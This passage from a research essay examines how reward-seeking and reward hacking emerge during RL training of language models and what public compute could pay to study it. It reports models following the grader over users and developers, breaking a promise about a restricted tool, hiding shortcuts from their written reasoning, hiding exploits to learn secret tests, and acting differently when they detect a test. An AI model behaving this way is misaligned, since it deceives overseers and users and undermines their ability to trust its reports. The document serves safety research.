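The o3 checkpoints mentioned earlier came from a run that trained the model for capabilities, without safety training. Højmark and colleagues used them to test whether the model did what its grader would reward even when its users or developers wanted something else.

Asking the model directly would not settle this, because it might recognise the question as a test. The team instead changed the model's beliefs through training. It wrote synthetic documents in which, for example, the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. It trained one copy of a checkpoint on those documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

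gap = (rate of the feature when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate when users want it and the grader doesn't)

A model that ignores both has a gap near zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. Swapping the preferences matters because, in early trials that described only one authority, models responded as if the others agreed with it, so the team couldn't tell which authority the models were following.

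Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour rose during the run, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little. The strength of the trend varied a good deal between tests. The team also tested the model on a more serious choice, in which it promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish the task without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
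|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader. Reading the model's written reasoning would have been a poor way to detect the change, because the two checkpoints discussed the grader at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts, in the team's tests of reward-seeking.

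The measurement also picked up differences the team already knew about. The team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version showed the largest gap in favour of whichever it had been trained to please. A version of gpt-oss-120b that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 moved far less, in line with Redwood's own impression of it.

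The main limitation is that all the o3 checkpoints came from one run. The model changed during that run, but a run with different tasks might have changed it differently. OpenAI hasn't said enough about the tasks for outsiders to guess which ones mattered.

Little of the work after obtaining the checkpoints was expensive. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens with a rank-32 LoRA adapter. At the Tinker rate given earlier, training two copies would cost about $150 for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 and about $18 for Qwen3-8B, excluding the cost of writing the documents and running the tests. Apollo has released its documents, so an outsider mainly lacks the checkpoints.

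Olmo 3 is the obvious substitute. vigji carried out the replication mentioned earlier during ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, and released the code, documents and adapters. It is encouraging that a course project could attempt this. The replication did not find the effect, but there are several possible explanations. Olmo's RL was much smaller than a frontier run and probably less varied, and a weaker model may have only a vague concept of a grader. The documents might also have failed to change the model's beliefs, as happened in some of Højmark's tests. Training a version of Olmo to please its grader, and checking that the method detects it, would help to rule out this last explanation.

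The three extra weeks of RL that produced Olmo 3.1 roughly doubled how often the model wrote that it might be under evaluation. A model probably needs some ability to recognize tests in order to tailor its behavior to please the grader, but recognizing a test doesn't mean it will do so.

Companies can also look inside a model while they train it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal activity distinguished environments that were easier to hack, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its training reward fell. Outsiders can use the same techniques on open models,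 but not on the checkpoints Anthropic studied.

### A penalty on the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have greatly overestimated how well the penalty worked. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

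The mechanism should also operate in small models, because the argument for it doesn't depend on model size. If a rollout loses reward for admitting a shortcut, a rollout that takes the same shortcut without mentioning it has a higher advantage, so GRPO makes unmentioned shortcuts more likely. This requires only that the model sometimes takes a shortcut without mentioning it, as Gemini already did.

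An outsider wouldn't need access to Gemini to test this. The three tricks in Golechha's environments leave traces in the code, so a program can count them regardless of what the reasoning contains. A researcher could train one group of models with a penalty for mentioning the tricks and another without it, then compare how often each group cheats silently. With three seeds per group, this would be the same size as the $16,000 comparison described earlier for Qwen3-8B on Tinker. The experiment could show how strong a penalty has to be before the reasoning becomes unreliable, and whether removing the penalty later makes it reliable again, but it could not show how often Gemini takes silent shortcuts.

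Golechha and colleagues found a similar effect in a different way, by varying the drift penalty, which keeps the model close to a copy of its earlier self. Olmo models trained with the penalty learned to cheat but often wrote reasoning about solving the problem properly, while those trained without it wrote about the cheat more often. One plausible reason is that the earlier copy seldom wrote about cheating, so writing about it counted as drift. The team does not claim a general effect, because it compared only a couple of pairs of runs. Anthropic's study had not described this side effect, so here a reproduction with open models raised a question that matters to the companies.

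### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

These studies show what happened in particular runs. In December 2026, a team led by Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research, with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published Trait Selection Decomposition, the framework mentioned earlier for measuring the training pressures on a trait. The team has tested it on several RL systems.

The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to RL, shows the basic idea. If an answer keeps the same trait score before and after an update, then

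change in the average trait = Cov(w, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer and w is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the answers that became more likely tend to have more of the trait. Suppose that 25% of answers contain flattery and an update makes those answers 10% more likely on average. The covariance is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, so flattery rises from 25% to 27.5%, whether or not the verifier measured it.

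The equation is always true, which limits what it can explain. It uses the probabilities from after the update, so it describes a change that has already happened. Predicting the change requires a further theory about which answers an update will favour, and the variety of the training tasks is relevant to that theory.

The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. If a million rollouts are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100,000 rollouts of practice. With 10,000 environments, it gets 100. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every environment, so it gets practice from all million rollouts in both cases.

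*Physics of RL*, an earlier LessWrong post, explored the idea in a toy model and found that reward-seeking could win even when it started very rare, provided that training was varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency required the variety to rise by a roughly constant factor.

If this applies to real models, experiments by outside researchers may systematically miss reward-seeking. Lambert estimates that the largest RL runs use about a million environments. A run of 100 million rollouts, roughly Beam's total, would then average about 100 rollouts per environment. Golechha's models, by contrast, practised three tricks on one kind of problem. Both Golechha's guess about memorisation and the absence of reward-seeking in Olmo fit the prediction, although neither study was designed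 to test it.

Varied training could still be beneficial if the prediction is right. It should favour arithmetic, careful reading and checking one's work over narrow tricks, because these skills also work across many environments. The danger depends on whether guessing what the grader will reward is easier to learn than doing the tasks, and on how often the two lead to different answers. A company with excellent verifiers might get a more capable model with little harmful reward-seeking.

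### What a small laboratory could test

Soubki and colleagues' experiments give a sense of how small a useful run can be. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They tested whether the model would learn to follow the suggestions anyway.

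Each run had 100 steps with 16 questions and 8 rollouts per question, or 12,800 rollouts. The experiment covered five levels of suggestion accuracy and a version without suggestions, with three seeds of each. It needed about 230,000 rollouts, less than half as many as one of the thousand-step runs costed earlier. The team measured flattery by giving the model the same question with two different wrong suggestions and recording how much its answer moved. The outcome differed between seeds when the suggestions were right half the time, so a single run would have been misleading even in this simple setting.

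Testing the prediction about variety requires a different design. A laboratory could plant a different flaw in each of many graders and show the model a description of how each grader works. It would train some models with 1 flaw, some with 10 and some with 100, using the same problems and the same number of rollouts. If the number of problems also changed, overfitting alone could produce a difference. After training, every model would get a grader with a flaw that none of them had seen. If the prediction is right, the models trained with more flaws should exploit the new one more often.

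At the rate used earlier for Qwen3-8B, a 100-step run with 512 rollouts per step costs about $270. Three levels of variety with three seeds each would therefore cost about $2,400, or $24,000 for runs of 1,000 steps. Testing the toy model's trade-off with four levels of variety, three starting frequencies and three seeds would take 36 runs and cost a little under $10,000 at 100 steps each. Researchers could set the starting frequency by fine-tuning, as described earlier.

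A clear positive result would be good evidence that variety has the predicted effect in that range. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because an 8-billion-parameter model might be unable to learn a general strategy for exploiting graders, or might need more than 100 steps to learn one. The laboratory also couldn't find out how often a frontier model reasons about its grader before RL begins, which determines where on the graph the model starts.

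### The case for needing a large run

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies use more RL and as models become better at recognising their situation. Their o3 results are the best evidence that the length of training matters, since the early and late checkpoints differed so much. The results on Olmo 3 are at least consistent with a threshold that smaller runs don't reach.

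Capability also affects which tricks a model can find. Researchers usually have to describe the tricks to a small model, in its prompt or in documents. The evaluation organisation METR, which Højmark and colleagues cite, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. A model that has to be told about three tricks is unlikely to invent an exploit like this, however long a university trains it.

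But a model can fail to learn to cheat even when it is capable of it. Both gpt-oss models failed to learn the tricks from documents alone, then learned them when the prompt contained hints. They were evidently capable of cheating but, without hints, had not tried it often enough for RL to reinforce it.

### The case for small models

Several mechanisms have appeared in small models much as theory predicts. A trait that the reward ignores can spread in a model with 500 million parameters, and models with 7 billion parameters can learn to cheat and produce reasoning that hides the cheating. Small models can also be easier to study because they are less likely to recognize that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues show that GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer that looked better. Testing a stronger model directly can therefore be less informative.

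However, small models' errors can be mistaken for misalignment. When Golechha's team applied Anthropic's scoring instructions to open models, some of the instructions, which were written with Claude in mind, counted garbled text or a misunderstood question as misalignment. The team replaced those instructions with a stricter judge. Otherwise, the reproduction might have looked much more successful than it was.

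Results were also mixed when Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the finding by Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI that RL on traits such as truthfulness improves behaviour in other situations. They used Tinker, a rank-32 adapter and 100 steps of 512 rollouts. The main results held with gpt-oss-20b, including better behaviour when a prompt pushed the model towards a bad persona, but the effects were much weaker with two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for the newer models, and that those models had less room to improve.

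OpenAI also made gpt-oss-20b, which may have helped the replication, just as Qwen's pretraining helped it learn from random rewards. The replication was clean on gpt-oss-20b but weak on the other two models, so a study's conclusion would have depended on which models it tried. All three runs used the same method and were far from the frontier. Researchers therefore need to know how much a result varies among models of similar size before they attribute a difference between a university's result and a company's to scale.

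The evidence supports relying on small runs more for the direction of an effect than for its frequency. If penalising open admissions makes small models hide their shortcuts, a company has good reason to check for the same thing in a large one, but not to expect the same percentage. Failing to find a behaviour in a small run is much weaker evidence than finding it, because the model may never have tried it, the tasks may have been too uniform, or the run may have ended too soon. The o3 team would have seen only a 16-point gap on broken promises if it had stopped at the early checkpoint.

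## What could shared compute for safety research pay for?

Watching a behaviour emerge late in training takes a long run, and few universities can pay for one alone. Governments, companies and charities now give researchers free computing, and some reserve it for AI safety. Its usefulness for RL depends on both the number of GPU-hours and whether a project can use hundreds of chips at once. Calculations in this section use $2.60 per H100-hour, the figure given earlier that allows for the rise in prices during 2026.

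### A cluster for safety researchers

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lets researchers use a cluster of 256 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, for free, and a dedicated team helps them. As of September 2025, new outside applicants needed an AI safety grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

Most of the projects that CAIS describes involve attacking, testing or slightly modifying finished models. One project cut Llama 2's refusal rate on harmful requests to below 1% for a few hundred dollars. Another built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions. Such work suits a shared cluster because it can be split into short jobs that each run on a few chips.

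RL on a large model is a worse fit. Chen's team aimed for at least ten servers per experiment, which means 80 chips, and a single project would rarely get much more of a shared cluster than that. Eighty A100s running all year supply

80 × 8,760 = 700,800 GPU-hours

Khatri's study of RL recipes used 400,000 GB200-hours. A GB200 can do about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an A100 can do 312 trillion, so the study used the equivalent of about 3.2 million A100-hours. That much computation would take four and a half years on 80 A100s, or 17 months on the whole CAIS cluster.

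The comparison slightly understates the A100's performance, because generating text depends heavily on memory speed, and the GB200's memory is only about four times as fast. If memory speed were all that mattered, the two durations would drop to 2.3 years and just under nine months. An equally thorough study of how reward hacking develops would presumably need a similar amount of compute.

Memory capacity is a tighter limit. If each A100 has 80 gigabytes, the 3.8 terabytes needed for ordinary training of Qwen3-235B would fill 47 of them. Training would therefore take up six of the ten servers, leaving four to generate rollouts. With 16-bit weights, those four would have room for about 108 rollouts of 32,000 tokens at once, compared with about 3,500 on the 192 H200s in Chen's run. A group with 80 A100s would do better to choose a smaller model or use LoRA.

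### Britain's national machines

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is much larger. According to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200s, each combining an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. That is about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. The OECD also lists Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs, but the UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith.

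Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or about $300 million (Olson, 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). If it were used constantly for five years, that would be $1.26 per GPU-hour, less than half the rental price, although the £225 million may not include electricity and staff.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, distributes the time through several routes. The table shows the most one project could get in 2026. The last column uses the earlier estimate of 18,700 GPU-hours for a thousand steps with Qwen3-235B and treats a GH200 as equal to an H200, which slightly overrates the GH200.

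| Route | Largest award | Time to use it | Average chips in use | Thousand-step runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rapid Access, for small companies and organisations | 20,000 | 3 months | 9 | 1 |
| Innovator | 150,000 | 6 months | 34 | 8 |
| AI Open Access | 1.4 million | 12 months | 160 | 75 |

Charities and nonprofits can apply through the Gateway route, so a small safety organisation could get enough computing time to test its software and do a pilot study. An Innovator award would cover the comparison of two rewards with three runs each, at about 112,000 GPU-hours. The largest AI Open Access award would cover Khatri's whole study, at about a million H100-hours.

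The two larger routes had closed by the end of July 2026, though, and AI Open Access was not aimed at safety. Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* ties AI Open Access to the government's AI for Science priorities, such as nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies. A study of RL might conceivably qualify under another priority, "AI-driven research and scientific discovery", but the applicant would have to argue that it does.

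The government published an evaluation of AIRR in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultants London Economics judged the programme's first stage a success and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. If those projects had divided a full year of Isambard-AI equally, each would have had about 115,000 GPU-hours, almost exactly the size of the six-run comparison. In practice, companies and public bodies also use the machine.

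London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period it studied. It added that, with further allocations on the way, including some for start-ups, "demand indicators are starting to already appear constrained by system capacity". The government plans to expand AIRR to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030.

A companion study by the consultancy Technopolis forecasts that British demand for AI compute will grow about thirtyfold by 2031, from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion. The starting figure is hard to believe, because it would keep about four million H100s busy around the clock, more than twice as many as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand. That would be at least 5 billion hours a year, and Isambard-AI can supply less than 1% of those hours. The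 two estimates probably measure different things, and neither is a safe basis for planning.

### American computing and British grants

The US National Science Foundation started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot combined time on government supercomputers with contributions from technology companies, and its first call for projects focused on safe and trustworthy AI. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run an operations centre that would turn the pilot into a lasting service.

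Pooling compute from many contributors suits researchers who each need a few chips. An RL run, or at least its trainer, has to fit on one machine, so the largest block of linked chips that NAIRR can assign to one project matters more for RL than the total number of chips. A central office could help by matching long runs to the few machines that can hold them.

The UK AI Security Institute supports outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million and several partners. It offers grants of up to £1 million, some with cloud credits. If a group spent the whole £1 million on GPU time, it would get about 510,000 GPU-hours, somewhat less than the 608,000 needed for six runs of R1-Zero's size, and would have nothing left for salaries. The same grant would pay for a lot of work with smaller models.

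### NVIDIA's pledge

In October 2026, NVIDIA promised $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. The company will provide access to computing, not cash, through British cloud companies that run its chips (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*). It had yet to agree on the providers, technical design and commercial terms.

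At $2.60, $50 million a year buys about 19.2 million H100-hours, equivalent to 2,200 H100s running constantly.

| Purchase | H100-hours | Share of one year's $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, published total | 147,000 | 0.8% |
| Six runs of R1-Zero's size | 608,000 | 3% |
| Khatri and colleagues' whole study | 1 million | 5% |
| An RL run as large as Beam's | up to 17.5 million | up to 91% |
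| A model trained with 10^26 operations | 80 to 187 million | 4 to 10 years' worth |

The figure in the Beam row is 7 million GB300-hours multiplied by 2.5 to allow for the faster chips. The pledge is very large compared with what most of the experiments discussed so far need. It would be enough to run Khatri's study about 19 times a year, or to give 100 research groups 192,000 GPU-hours each.

The number of hours depends on how NVIDIA values its gift. If it uses a list price of $5 per H100-hour, a year's contribution would buy 10 million hours instead of 19 million. Dina also notes that NVIDIA is paying for time on its own chips, sold by its own partners. That could restrict the choice of hardware, but it seems a milder conflict of interest than researchers taking compute from the company whose model they are investigating.

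Most of the compute will go to the wider British safety community, and the rest to Imperial College London and two laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. Imperial had not said which projects would benefit, according to Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*. Saran (2026) reported in June, in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, that laboratories at Oxford and University College London had also received £60 million. If these are BOLD and SOFAIR, they will have money for staff as well as compute.

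The planned work covers secure agents, the security of open models and ways to reduce threats. It uses two of NVIDIA's own products for running and protecting agents. A study of how reward hacking develops during training could fit within this scope. But most security work on agents starts from a finished model, so reviewers could easily fill the programme with projects that never run RL.

### What a long run needs besides GPU-hours

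An Innovator award of 150,000 GPU-hours could run 34 GPUs for six months or 512 GPUs for 12 days. Either option would work about equally well for testing hundreds of finished models. An RL run with Qwen3-235B couldn't use the 34-GPU option, because 34 H200s could barely hold the training data and a copy of the model for generation.

Shared supercomputers usually put jobs in a queue and stop any job after a day or so. RL software can save its state and restart, but it may lose the rollouts in progress. If each restart wasted 93 minutes, the median length of Microsoft AI's software engineering rollouts, a run restarted daily would lose about 6% of its time, which is tolerable. Waiting three days in the queue between one-day jobs would be much worse, since a three-week run would then take almost three months.

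Sandboxes are another difficulty. Each GH200 in Isambard-AI has 72 processor cores, so a run on 256 of them would have over 18,000, far more than 512 coding sandboxes need. But these cores use the Arm design, and most ready-made sandboxes are for Intel and AMD processors, so someone would have to rebuild them or accept slow emulation. Supercomputer operators also tend to restrict internet access and container software, which is reasonable when a model in training is writing the code. Training without containers, as in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, might avoid some of these problems.

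A group could instead rent its sandboxes from a cloud company, if the supercomputer's rules let it connect to them. At Amazon's ratio of 1.7% to 4.0% of GPU costs, sandboxes for a run worth $2.9 million would cost another $50,000 to $118,000. That is small compared with the value of the GPU time, but the group would have to pay it in cash. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* states that "No funding is provided" through the Gateway route, and AI Open Access provides none either.

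Engineers' salaries also have to come from some other budget. Given the trouble Chen's team had with sandboxes, CAIS's support team looks like an advantage of its cluster, even though the chips are old. A programme with newer chips could also pay a few engineers to maintain one working RL set-up for everyone, so that groups don't each run into the same account limits and library conflicts.

### Reserving part of a national machine

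A government could set aside part of a national supercomputer for safety research. A tenth of Isambard-AI would be about 545 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used for R1, and would supply 4.8 million GPU-hours a year, worth about $12 million at $2.60 an hour. The planned expansion of AIRR would make such a share easier to set aside, because a twentieth of the enlarged AIRR would equal its entire 2025 capacity.

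Holding the chips as one block would remove the queue, which matters more for RL than for most other work, but it would leave hundreds of chips idle whenever no safety project was ready to run. The operator could let other jobs use the idle chips if they stop at short notice.

If demand is already approaching AIRR's capacity, giving hours to safety research would leave fewer for fields such as medicine and materials science, and ministers would have to defend that choice. The case is strongest for runs that nobody outside the companies can do at present. Researchers who only want to test finished models can use the ordinary access routes.

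### One large open run

Another proposal is for a public body or nonprofit to carry out one long RL run and publish everything from it. A run with ten times the compute of Ai2's extension of Olmo 3.1 would take 1.13 million H100-hours, or three months on 512 chips, and cost about $2.9 million. It would be only a fifteenth of the size of Beam's run.

Ai2's releases are the nearest precedent. Ai2 describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used Olmo 3's preference data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes to change steps in the training and see what happened. Goodfire could not have done this with the finished model alone. The project dealt with training on people's preferences, so it provides little evidence about long RL runs with tools, but the same materials would be useful for studying those.

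The main benefit of saved checkpoints is that researchers can branch from them. To find out whether the higher length limit made R1-Zero write "wait" more often, an outsider must first repeat 8,200 steps, at a cost of about $208,000. With a checkpoint from just before the change, the researcher could go straight to the experiment, continuing for 500 steps with the old limit and 500 with the new one, three times each:

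6 × 500 steps × 9.75 GPU-hours per step ≈ 29,000 GPU-hours

That costs about $76,000, or somewhat more because late steps produce longer text. Researchers would also save the $208,000 on every later question about the same part of the run.

To make branching possible, the organisers would have to save the full training state as well as the weights, because a branch that starts without the optimiser's running averages can behave differently for a while. For a model of R1's size, the weights take up 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits and the full training state about 10.7. Saving the weights every 50 steps and the full state every 1,000 would need nearly 400 terabytes for a run of R1-Zero's length. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storage would cost about $93,000 a year.

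Storing the text is far cheaper. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, they would take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Anyone with the text could search for the first rollout in which the model tried a particular trick, without using a GPU. DeepSeek and the other companies could publish at least some of the text from finished runs, but unfortunately they seldom do.

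Choosing a model would involve a compromise. Few groups can load a model with 671 billion parameters, even if its checkpoints are public. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, so a student could run any checkpoint on one H100, but a model that small may be too weak to find subtle flaws in its graders.

The tasks matter at least as much, because clean mathematics problems would give the model little to exploit. The organisers would need to vary the tasks, leave some known flaws in the graders, and keep a private record of those flaws to measure which ones the model exploits. They might also have to restrict access to some checkpoints if the model became good at something dangerous, such as hacking into computers.

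### Help from AI companies and nonprofit laboratories

AI companies could contribute too. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies will add up to £200 million in credits and model access to a new British laboratory. This sets a precedent for the amount of help, but RL research needs a somewhat different kind. Credits for using a finished model can pay for judges, synthetic documents and searches for weak tests, but they don't let a researcher train the model or see an earlier version of it.

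Doing more would cost a company little. A thousandth of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 is $50 million, the same as a year of NVIDIA's pledge. The company could use that compute to run experiments that outsiders design, on its own checkpoints and environments, and return the measurements. Outsiders would have to trust the company to run the experiments as agreed and to allow publication of embarrassing results. Permission to publish can't be taken for granted, since Thinking Machines' grants require approval before some publications.

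A nonprofit laboratory could do the work without that dependence. Lambert founded Trillium Labs to work on post-training. In a talk at Cornell in November 2026, he compared complete post-training today with pretraining at the start of 2023, when most outsiders were losing the means to do it. He thinks the problem can be solved with a lot of funding and commitment.

Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists six questions that he thinks the published literature badly neglects. Two of them are how to build open RL environments at scale and how to design sound experiments for large-scale post-training. He connects a third, how developers create a model's character, directly to safety. A laboratory that worked on the first two would produce the tasks and methods that a shared run requires.

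A nonprofit laboratory also keeps its engineers from one project to the next, while a university group loses its best-trained people when students graduate. But a young nonprofit lacks a university's teaching income and existing clusters, so it has to persuade donors to pay for chips and salaries every year.

### Are chips the main constraint?

Someone could accept these sums and still think more compute is the wrong thing to ask for. AIRR had enough capacity for its users in the period London Economics studied, so a shortage of compute time apparently didn't hold British researchers back. Many useful experiments are also cheap. The shortest version of the test of whether varied flaws teach a model to exploit new ones would cost about $2,400, so for that experiment a competent person with a free month is harder to find than the compute.

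Access to companies' checkpoints is an even better example of something that funding for compute can't provide. Højmark's method costs little to apply, but a university could spend NVIDIA's entire pledge and still not have access to the o3 checkpoints, or to companies' private environments and the flaws in them.

However, the evidence from AIRR is weaker than it looks, because researchers plan their projects around the compute they expect to get. Someone who knows that the usual award is 10,000 GPU-hours doesn't apply for a three-month run on 512 chips, so the lack of such applications can be mistaken for a lack of need. A funder could test this cheaply by announcing one large block of compute time, with engineers to support the work, and counting the serious proposals.

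Shared compute could also provide some checkpoints, because a large open run would create them. They would be worse than o3's checkpoints for learning about o3 itself, but might be better for studying how reward-seeking develops, since outside researchers would know every training task and could branch the run from any point.

The cost of tasks and staff is harder to address. If the $2.9 million open run needed 5,000 new tasks at $1,000 each and four engineers for a year at an assumed full cost of $200,000 each, the tasks would cost $5 million and the engineers $800,000. Chips would then account for only a third of the $8.7 million total. Even if a donor supplied every GPU-hour, the organisers would still have to raise the other $5.8 million. If they used free tasks instead, such as the 21,336 from SWE-rebench, the total would fall to $3.7 million and chips would make up almost 80% of it.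 So whether compute is the main constraint on this run depends largely on whether open tasks are good enough.

The community only has to pay for tasks once, as with a shared run. A university that buys 1,000 tasks for a single experiment gets poor value, but 50 groups could use the same published collection, at least until models learned to solve it.

### One large run or many grants?

A funder with $10 million for compute could support very different kinds of research. The table uses Tinker's rates for Qwen3-8B and leaves out the cost of tasks and salaries.

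| Use of the money | Cost of each | Number for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Two rewards on Qwen3-8B, 3 seeds each | $16,000 | 625 |
| Two rewards on Qwen3-8B, 16 seeds each | $85,000 | 117 |
| Two rewards on Qwen3-235B for 1,000 steps, 3 runs each | $291,000 | 34 |
| Two rewards at R1-Zero's size, 3 runs each | $1.6 million | 6 |
| Open run ten times the size of Olmo 3.1's extension | $2.9 million | 3 |
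| RL run as large as Beam's | up to $46 million | none |

Small grants let many people try ideas that a committee would never have chosen. They also fund repeated runs and tests on a second family of models. Earlier results, such as those from training Qwen with random rewards, showed that both are necessary. If one group makes a mistake, the others are unaffected. But even 625 comparisons of short runs on an 8-billion-parameter model will not reveal a behaviour that requires a stronger model, a million varied rollouts or several thousand steps.

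A single large run might show a behaviour that no small run shows, but everyone who studies it would be studying the same training history. If its model turned out unusually honest or unusually prone to cheating, nobody could tell whether the training recipe or chance was responsible. Højmark's o3 results already have this limitation. A bug in one grader would also affect every paper based on the run.

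Branches make up for part of this. Suppose the funder pays $2.9 million for one open run and regularly saves the full training state. A branch that continues for 2% of the run's length costs about $59,000, so a comparison of two conditions, with three branches per condition, costs about $353,000. The remaining $7.1 million would pay for about 20 such comparisons, which different groups could propose after looking at the published rollouts.

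The branches would all share the early history of the original run, so they could show what a change does at a given point but not how often the model would have reached that point. To learn that, the funder would have to repeat the whole run. Three copies of it would cost $8.8 million and leave enough for only three comparisons. It would probably be better to start with one copy and hold back some of the money until researchers find a behaviour in it worth trying to reproduce.
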